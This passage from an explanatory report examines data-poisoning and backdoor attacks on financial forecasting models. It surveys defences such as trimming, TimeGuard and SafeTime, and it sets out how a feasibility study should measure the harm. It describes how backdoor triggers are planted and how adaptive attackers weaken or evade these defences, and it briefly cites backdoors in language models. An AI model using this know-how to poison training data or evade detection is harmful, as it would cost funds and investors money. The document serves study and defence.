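General-purpose defences against poisoning often try to remove the examples that disagree with the rest. Trimmed regression, which Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues developed for poisoned data in 2018, does this repeatedly:

1. Estimate how many training examples could be false.
2. Pick a random subset that leaves out that many examples, and fit the model to it.
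3. Measure the fitted model's error on every example, including those left out.
4. Keep the examples with the smallest errors, leaving out the same number as before.
5. Fit the model again, and repeat the last two steps until the fit stops improving.

Trimming works well if false examples stand out from the pattern in the genuine ones. Calder's record has almost no real pattern to fit, so the largest errors come mainly from the days when the share moved most. Trimming would therefore remove many of the returns distorted by 2 percent edits, since those are often unusually large. It would remove few of the careful forger's altered returns, which are about the size of ordinary ones.

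Discarding those days can do more harm than the forgery. Suppose Calder's ten-year record includes ten genuine falls of 8 percent. Removing them raises the average daily return by about 0.03 percentage points, or 8 points a year. It also removes about a fifth of the variance, if the other daily returns have a standard deviation of 1 percent. A model trained on the remaining data would overstate the gains from owning the share and understate the risk.

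A fund can avoid discarding real crashes by checking extreme prices before treating them as errors. A real crash appears in every vendor's price history, and usually in the news and trading volume, while a forged one may appear in only one file.

Trimming discards examples that the model fits badly, but Obioma and colleagues also point out that an attacker designs a backdoor's target pattern so that the model can learn it and therefore fit it well. They tested a related defence that excluded outlying values from the training calculation. Where it did not hurt ordinary forecasts too much, the BackTime attack's success rate was 89.6 percent with the defence and 89.3 percent without it.

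### Detectors that look for triggers

People can't reliably spot small alterations in a time series by eye, so Lin and colleagues used anomaly detectors to test whether BackTime's changes were noticeable. Two detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.65. The score is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen altered item as more suspicious than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. At 0.65, a fund that investigated the most suspicious stretches would still spend much of its time on unaltered data.

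Detectors that inspect the live input did no better. *TimeGuard* adapted three from image classification and tested them on traffic, weather and electrical transformer data. The best scored about 0.55 on average. The slowest took 278 seconds to process 200 inputs, compared with 2.5 seconds for the forecasting model alone. In one test on weather data, a detector scored 0.30, so it usually rated triggered inputs as more normal than clean ones. Reversing its ratings would have raised the score to 0.70, but a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell when to reverse them.

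### TimeGuard

The defence in *TimeGuard* does not try to identify every poisoned example. It begins training on examples that are likely to be clean and adds others gradually. It judges each series separately, since an attacker may poison only a few of them, and works as follows:

1. Train a second model to run backwards, reconstructing past values from future ones. Mark the fifth of examples that it reconstructs best. A backdoor teaches a model to go from trigger to target pattern, and the reverse link may be weaker.
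2. Compare the shape of each example with its closest matches, and mark the fifth that resemble their matches least. Poisoned examples tend to look alike because they repeat the attacker's patterns.
3. Train the forecasting model for ten rounds on the examples with both marks.
4. Over the next 90 rounds, let the training set grow to half of all examples, choosing those that are unlike their neighbours and that the model already forecasts well.

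The second step rests on a mathematical argument about a simplified model that forecasts by averaging the outcomes of similar past examples. When the trigger appears, the forecast moves closer to the target pattern if many poisoned examples closely resemble the live input, and further from it if many honest examples do too. This is why accidental matches weakened the backdoor in Calder's shares. Since the attacker benefits from repeating similar poisoned examples, the defender can look for that repetition.

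On the California traffic data, the defence raised the average error between the forecasts and BackTime's target pattern from 14.2 to 39.3, while the error on clean inputs rose by only 2.5 percent. The best earlier defence reached 22.4 and needed data already known to be clean. The new defence also worked against random triggers, a trigger designed from the frequencies in the data, and BadTime. It was less successful against BackTime on the transformer data, where the error against the target rose from 0.81 to 1.44 and the error on clean inputs rose by 14 percent. The error against the target measures how far forecasts moved from what the attacker wanted, not how accurate they were when the trigger was present.

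The researchers also tried an attacker who knew about both selection tests. This attacker made the link between trigger and target work in both directions and varied the poisoned examples. This weakened the defence, reducing the error against the target from 39.3 to 30.6, but the error was still double that of the undefended models.

The defence makes forecasts less accurate when the data is honest, because it leaves out half of the examples whether or not anyone has poisoned them. On unpoisoned traffic data, it raised the average forecasting error by 1.8 percent. *TimeGuard* reports that the largest increase was 3.5 percent, but its figures for one model show the error rising from 15.68 without the defence to 16.70 with it, an increase of 6.5 percent.

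The test closest to share prices used the daily exchange rates of eight countries. On two of the three models, the defence moved forecasts away from BackTime's target pattern, raising their error against it about fivefold, and slightly improved forecasts on clean inputs. On the third, that error rose by only 30 percent and forecasts on clean inputs became 24 percent worse. These results are encouraging, but exchange rates usually stay close to the previous day's level, so they are easier to predict than returns, which are nearly unpredictable.

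The similarity test could work poorly on returns. It gives most weight to the few days on either side of the boundary between past and future, and short runs of random numbers often look alike. With this weighting, a typical window among 2,500 windows of random returns would have a correlation above 0.8 with 20 others. Clean examples could therefore look nearly as repetitive as poisoned ones. *TimeGuard* acknowledges a similar problem when an attacker copies patterns that are already common in clean data.

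### SafeTime

Obioma and colleagues developed SafeTime, which looks for the false outcomes that follow triggers rather than the triggers themselves. A model trained to minimise squared errors learns the average outcome that follows each pattern. If an attacker wants a forecast of a 5 percent rise in Calder, the planted rises can be 3, 5 or 7 percent and take different shapes, but they must average about 5 percent more than what would naturally have followed. Varying the trigger does not remove this evidence, and adding examples to strengthen the backdoor makes the evidence stronger.

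The defender doesn't know where the false outcomes are, so SafeTime searches for them before training:

1. Find movements that are unusual for the time of day.
2. Check whether their shapes recur within a series or across several series more often than shapes at the same time on other days.
3. Identify the affected series, without letting any series provide the evidence against itself.
4. Use unsuspected series to predict each suspect's normal behaviour, and check whether the repeated shape remains in the part they can't explain.
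5. Replace every training answer for a flagged series with an estimate from the unflagged ones. Leave the inputs unchanged, so that any trigger now comes before an ordinary outcome.
6. Train the forecasting model in the usual way.

The tests used six forecasting models and five datasets, three of traffic and one each of weather and electricity use. The table gives the percentage of triggered forecasts that were closer to BackTime's target than to what really happened. Some forecasts are closer to the target by chance, so the second column gives the rate for undefended models without a trigger.

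| Dataset | No trigger | No defence | TimeGuard | SafeTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (PEMS03) | 18.2 | 78.7 | 20.1 | 16.2 |
| Traffic (PEMS04) | 20.6 | 70.7 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| Traffic (PEMS08) | 21.7 | 74.6 | 24.4 | 19.6 |
| Weather | 12.3 | 88.0 | 69.2 | 11.2 |
| Electricity | 2.8 | 85.4 | 17.8 | 2.3 |

SafeTime removed almost all of the trigger's effect on every dataset. It also reduced the average error on clean inputs by 8 percent, because the poisoning had been making ordinary forecasts worse. TimeGuard worked nearly as well on traffic data but poorly on weather data. The delayed attack by Liu and colleagues had an average success rate of 54 percent without a defence, 55 percent with TimeGuard and 32 percent with SafeTime. SafeTime also removed most of the effect of two other published attacks. SafeTime's developers ran the comparison themselves, though they used TimeGuard's official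 code and settings.

False alarms were rare on large datasets. When Obioma and colleagues ran SafeTime on unpoisoned data, it flagged 16 of 1,177 series, but eight of them were among the 21 weather series. Replacing the forecasts for those eight raised the average weather forecasting error by 4.4 percent, and one model's error by 37 percent. An attacker could also cause false alarms deliberately. When the researchers planted decoys in a tenth of the series in another test, SafeTime flagged every decoy. It still found 626 of the 627 series they had attacked, and the typical error on clean data rose by only 1.6 percent.

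In the hardest tests, the attacker knew the SafeTime defence's algorithm and settings and could run it on each version of the poisoned data before choosing one. Attacks on many series at once still failed. Triggers in the main versions of these attacks raised the success rate by 61 to 95 percentage points before the defence and by no more than 1.5 points after it.

The attacker did better by poisoning only one series. On the electricity data, SafeTime missed one of the 96 poisoned series, so the attacker restored the other 95. With the defence, the trigger's effect fell from 54 to 50 percentage points in one version of this attack and from 57 to 56 in another. SafeTime also missed an attack on a single traffic sensor that used a few small triggers, although that backdoor was much weaker. It did catch other attacks on single series. Giving up 95 series would be a serious setback for someone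 trying to disrupt a power network, but a dishonest trader may need to poison the prices of only one share.

Obioma and colleagues did not test SafeTime on prices, and two of its assumptions suit prices badly. SafeTime compares movements at the same time on different days, but daily closing prices provide only one value a day. Minute-by-minute prices would allow the comparison, although returns depend on the time of day much less than traffic does. SafeTime also needs the other series to predict a flagged one well. In the traffic and electricity data, the other series typically explained 93 to 98 percent of the flagged one's variation, but a single company's share price often moves on news that affects no other company. If SafeTime flagged Calder, it would replace the share's real returns with estimates based on the rest of the market. This would remove the forged pattern, but also any real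 pattern specific to Calder that the fund hoped to find.

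## What a feasibility study would have to measure

No published experiment traces the effect of a false price from a stored record to a fund's profits. Researchers have tested parts of this process, but with different data, models and attackers, so nobody can simply combine their results. Zeng and colleagues call for stress tests that cover a financial model's whole life cycle, and they name manipulation that persists through updates as one of the least understood problems.

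### Five links in a chain

For poisoned price history to matter, five things must happen:

1. Someone becomes able to alter a copy of the history, or to distort the record by trading.
2. The misleading prices survive the fund's checks.
3. The model trained on them makes different forecasts.
4. Those forecasts change the fund's trades.
5. The changed trades earn the attacker money or cost the fund money.

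Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five links independently has a 60 percent chance of holding. All five would then hold only about 8 percent of the time. At 80 percent each, all five would hold about a third of the time.

This multiplication assumes that the links are independent, which they probably aren't. A fund that lets any employee edit its research files may also skip data checks and trade on weak forecasts. Suppose each link has a 90 percent chance of holding at the half of funds that are careless, and a 30 percent chance at the half that are careful. The average chance per link is still 60 percent, but the whole chain holds 30 percent of the time, almost always at a careless fund.

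A change that makes one link more likely to succeed can also make another less likely to. For example, small edits might survive the checks 90 percent of the time and change trades 30 percent of the time, while large edits survive 30 percent of the time and change trades 90 percent of the time. Multiplying the average rates for the two links, 60 percent each, gives 36 percent, but the true figure is 27 percent for either size of edit.

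Attacking more funds raises the chance of at least one success only if their defences differ. An attacker with an 8 percent chance at each of 20 independent funds would succeed at least once about 80 percent of the time. If all 20 used the same vendor's cleaned file, the attack would mostly succeed or fail at all of them together. The chance of any success might stay near 8 percent, but a successful attack would cause much larger losses.

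Researchers should carry the same edits to the price data through every stage and record where each attack fails. They can't measure how often anyone could alter the data this way, because the experiment starts with data that has already been altered.

### Shares, models and attackers

Gallagher and colleagues tested poisoning on one share and one kind of network, and their attack changed labels instead of prices. A stronger study would draw several hundred shares at random from groups with high, medium and low trading volume, and include companies that later failed.

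Selecting targets at random matters because an attack may work only on the examples its inventors chose. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) retested published attacks on image classifiers, picking targets at random and running most tests 100 times. Success depended heavily on which categories of picture the attacker tried to confuse, and earlier papers had often used only a few. In one test, with models trained from scratch on data that included 500 poisoned pictures, five of six attacks succeeded less than 3 percent of the time.

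The study would need to test at least four kinds of model: a linear model, decision trees, a neural network and a pre-trained forecaster. It would also need more than one method of attack, because a model that resists one can be vulnerable to another. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* reports tests on Ford shares in which the model that best resisted orders tailored to each moment was the most easily fooled by a fixed sequence of orders.

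A pre-trained forecaster used without further training learns nothing from a fund's price history. False prices reach it only as inputs, so any harm comes from a deployment-time attack. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) used six forecasters this way and compared them with five models trained separately for each share. To test poisoning, researchers would have to further train a copy of the forecaster on the altered history and then give it accurate inputs. They should also choose the forecaster carefully, since *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) found that general pre-training did not reliably produce good results on financial data. Some models in that paper ranked shares well despite forecasting returns poorly, so the feasibility study should measure rankings too.

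The researchers should edit prices before any other data preparation and keep each false closing price between the day's high and low. They should then recompute the adjustments, returns, windows and labels, as a fund's own programs would. After that, they should apply the cleaning rules, choose the model settings and retrain monthly, with both rolling and growing windows. They should test several versions of the retraining, because Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor in their language models, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed poisoned and clean examples.

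Testing three attackers would cover the likely range of knowledge about the fund. The first has the fund's model, data and settings. The second knows which vendor and type of model the fund uses, and practises on a substitute. The third has only public prices and guesses at the rest. Whether the attack is feasible could depend on how much the attacker knows. In one of Schwarzschild and colleagues' tests, an attack that succeeded every time against a known model succeeded only 10.5 percent of the time against unfamiliar ones.

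The computing is manageable. Testing four kinds of model on six price histories, three with an attacker's edits and three for comparison, would take 2,400 runs at 100 repetitions each. Retraining monthly for five years would turn these into 144,000 fits, of which 36,000 would be for the neural network. If each neural network fit took a minute, one machine would finish them in 25 days. The pre-trained forecaster would take longer and might need fewer repetitions.

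### What to compare the attack with

A poisoned model's losses are weak evidence that the attack worked, because models trained on clean data lose money too. The table lists the comparisons that would isolate the effect of the poisoning.

| Training history | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | The attack's total effect |
| Unaltered, with training started from different random parameters | How much results vary without any attack |
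| The same number and size of edits, on random days | How much the attacker gains by choosing the days |
| Natural vendor errors | Whether the attack does more harm than mistakes that funds already live with |

The last comparison needs realistic errors, such as missed dividends, mistyped closing prices and late corrections. Researchers could get these from an old download of a vendor's price history, then train one model on it and another on a newer download covering the same years. If the predictions of those two models differed as much as those of the clean and poisoned models, poisoning would add little to a problem that funds already have.

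The study should also measure the effect of the number of false prices separately from the effect of their share of the data. Souly and colleagues found that the number mattered for language models. In the one-weight model of Calder Freight's returns, the share mattered instead. Neither may be enough alone to predict an attack's success. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept 1 percent of the pictures poisoned and changed the size of the training set, the attacks' success rates showed no consistent trend.

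A first test of whether harm depends on the number of edits or their share of the data could compare three versions of Calder's history, with 25 edits among 250 daily returns, 25 among 2,500, and 250 among 2,500. The first two versions should be equally damaging if the number determines the harm, and the first and last should be if the share does. Because the nine extra years of data also add older market conditions, the researchers should repeat the test by adding other companies' returns from the same year instead.

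### Profit, loss and detection

The main outcomes for the victim are profit after trading costs, the volatility of its returns and the largest fall in its portfolio's value from a peak, rather than forecasting error. For a backdoor, the researchers should also count the trades it causes, separately for when the trigger appears and when only a similar pattern appears. Souly and colleagues ran a comparable check by testing their models on phrases that resembled the trigger.

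A study would have to calculate the attacker's profit or loss separately, because a loss for the fund may not be a gain for anyone else. Suppose a false forecast makes a fund buy $2 million of Calder, which trades $40 million a day with a daily volatility of 1 percent. The purchase would raise the price by about 0.22 percent under the square-root rule. An attacker who already held $1 million of shares and sold them at the higher price would gain about $2,200. Trading those shares would cost $3,500 at the 0.35 percent rate used in Zhang and Li's backtest, so the attacker would lose about $1,300 even if every technical stage of the attack worked.

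If ten funds made the same purchase together, the price would rise by about 0.71 percent and the attacker would make roughly $3,600 after trading costs. That figure excludes the cost of the forgery and the effect of the attacker's own sales on the price. The study therefore has to measure how many models the same error affects. Researchers could build 20 models with different inputs, horizons and settings, train them all on the same vendor's history, and count how many buy Calder on the same day with and without the edits.

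A study should compare detection methods at the same false-alarm rate, since a detector that flags everything will catch every forgery. At one false alarm per 10,000 closes, a fund that follows 3,000 shares would have about 75 genuine prices to investigate each year. Researchers should calibrate each detector to that rate on unaltered data that includes real crashes. A weak detector may still be useful. If it has a 5 percent chance of catching each forged close, independently of the others, it has a 72 percent chance of flagging at least one of 25. The fund would then have to recognise the flagged price as tampering rather than a typing error.

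### How much of the result could be luck

Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above the return on cash divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. A strategy that earns 10 percentage points a year more than cash, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has an annual ratio of 1. Poisoning that halved the excess return without changing the standard deviation would lower the ratio to 0.5.

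Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, worked out how accurately past returns reveal the true ratio. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), which evaluates trading strategies, gives the variance of an estimate from *T* daily returns as

(1 + *S*²/2) / (*T* − 1)

where *S* is the daily Sharpe ratio. Five years contain about 1,250 trading days, and *S* is usually so small that the first bracket is close to 1. The standard error is then about 0.028 for a daily ratio. Multiplying by the square root of 250 gives 0.45 for an annual one, provided that returns on different days are unrelated. A strategy with a true ratio of 1 could therefore easily show anything from 0.1 to 1.9 over five years.

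Comparing two strategies adds their errors together. If the estimates are independent, the standard error of the difference is 0.45 × √2, or 0.63, which would hide a fall from 1 to 0.5. But a clean model and a poisoned one that trade on the same days share most of their good and bad luck. O'Connor (2024), in *Revisiting Hypothesis Testing with the Sharpe Ratio*, sets out a formula that allows for this. When daily ratios are small, the standard error over *Y* years is close to

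√(2 × (1 − ρ) / *Y*)

where ρ is the correlation between the two strategies' returns. The last column of the table shows how large a fall would have to be for a test at the usual threshold of two standard errors to detect it 80 percent of the time.

| Correlation | Standard error over five years | Detectable fall in annual Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
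| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

Even with a correlation of 0.9, a test would miss a fall of 0.5 about three times in ten. Hourly prices would not help, because precision depends mainly on the length of the period rather than the number of prices in it. In O'Connor's example, with a correlation of 0.8 and 30 years of monthly returns, a test would detect the difference between annual ratios of 0.35 and 0.52 only 32 percent of the time.

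Testing more shares is the practical way to gain precision. If the differences between clean and poisoned strategies were independent across 50 shares, averaging them would reduce the standard error from 0.20 to about 0.03. If the differences had a correlation of 0.1 between shares, the standard error would fall only to 0.07, and adding more shares could not bring it below 0.06.

These figures assume that returns follow a bell curve and that volatility is steady. Ledoit and Wolf (2008), in *Robust performance hypothesis testing with the Sharpe ratio*, show that the simple test is unreliable when these assumptions fail. Their alternative repeatedly draws random blocks of consecutive days from the record, which preserves runs of volatile days, and recalculates the difference each time. It keeps the two strategies' returns for each day together. This gives a more reliable margin of error, but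 it can't make up for too little data. O'Connor criticises Ledoit and Wolf for demonstrating the method on two hedge funds with uncorrelated returns over only ten years, where it had little chance of detecting a real difference.

Training adds another source of chance variation. Barendse and Cheng (2026), in *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning*, found that errors in fitted forecasts can distort the usual margins of error even when the data cover many assets, partly because forecasts for different assets often use the same or correlated inputs. Their correction doesn't apply directly to a poisoning study, because it estimates what the information would be worth to someone who knew the true expected returns, while a poisoning study concerns the models that funds actually fit. Researchers should still retrain the models on different samples of past data and report how much the results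 vary.

Barendse and Cheng's results can also help in choosing the victim's strategy. In their data, the strongest of the strategies that bought the shares with the highest forecasts and bet against those with the lowest did significantly better than the market. None of the strategies that used forecasts to decide when to invest in the whole market did. The first kind makes a better test because a strategy with no real profit has little for an attacker to destroy.

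Trying many attacks and reporting only the most harmful would also mislead. If the standard error is 0.20 and someone tries 100 useless attacks whose results are independent, the most harmful one will appear to lower the Sharpe ratio by about 0.5. To avoid this, the study would need to specify the main attacks before seeing any results and keep a list of every other attempt. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* kept such a list. After 545 trials and with only 139 test days, one strategy needed a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 a day, or about 4 a year, to match the best result expected from luck, and none of the paper's strategies came close to that.

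### Simulated markets

Researchers can test the effect of forged records by replaying real prices, because editing a stored file doesn't change market prices. If the fund's trades are large, the test can include an estimate of how much they would have changed the price.

Replay is less suitable for studying an attacker who distorts the record by trading. In the simulator that Goldblum and colleagues built, an added order counts as filled as soon as anyone trades at its price. A real order would wait behind earlier ones, and other traders might respond to it. An agent-based simulator can include both effects, because its traders are programs that react to one another's orders.

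Simulation also removes the shortage of data. With a thousand simulated years, the standard error at a correlation of 0.9 would be 0.014. This precise answer might still be wrong for real markets, so researchers should first check that the simulator reproduces features of real markets that they didn't build into it. These could include how often extreme days occur, how volatile periods cluster, and how far large orders move prices.

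### Safe conduct and private data

Researchers can run this study without trading in a live market. Trading to plant a false pattern could be illegal manipulation whatever the researcher's purpose, and it would cost other investors money. If someone uploaded an altered price file to a public site without a clear label, strangers could train models on it for years. The researchers should keep such files on isolated computers, mark every false value, and hold no positions in the companies they study.

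If the work exposes a weakness at a particular vendor, the researchers should tell that vendor privately and allow time for repairs before publishing. Software makers often get about 90 days, but a data vendor might need longer because correcting its own database doesn't correct the copies customers have already downloaded. The paper could describe the method and the defences but leave out the dates and sizes of the most effective edits to the price histories of real shares.

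Outsiders can't supply some of the most important information. Only vendors and funds know who can change old prices, how often those prices are changed, and which changes their checks catch. Only funds know how they turn forecasts into orders. Regulators can compare confidential records from many firms, which would show how many rely on the same price history and trade in the same direction.

A regulator could also run a blind test that keeps each firm's model secret. It would send volunteer firms several versions of a price history, some accurate, some with natural errors and some forged, without revealing which was which. Each firm would run them through its usual checks and training on an isolated system, then report which versions it rejected and how its simulated trades changed. The firms would know they were being tested and might check more carefully than usual, so the results would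 probably overstate how vigilant they normally are.

### Results that would count against the threat

Any of the following results, if it held across the range of shares and models, would be good evidence that the threat is minor:

- Carefully chosen edits do no more harm than random edits or natural vendor errors.
- The attack works only when the attacker has a copy of the fund's model.
- Ordinary checks, at an affordable rate of false alarms, expose nearly every altered history before training.
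- Forecasts change, but trades after costs barely do.
- The effect disappears at the next retraining, before the attacker can profit from it.
- The attacker's costs exceed the gains even when many funds make the same mistake.

The second result would still leave employees as a danger. The last would make an attack by someone seeking profit less plausible, but not one by a saboteur, who might accept a loss.

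A study that finds no harm is weak evidence that poisoning is harmless unless its test was precise. If a study measured no change in the Sharpe ratio with a standard error of 0.20, the true fall could still be as large as 0.4. Ruling out a fall of more than 0.1 would require a standard error of about 0.05. For a single pair of strategies whose returns have a correlation of 0.9, that would take 80 years of data.
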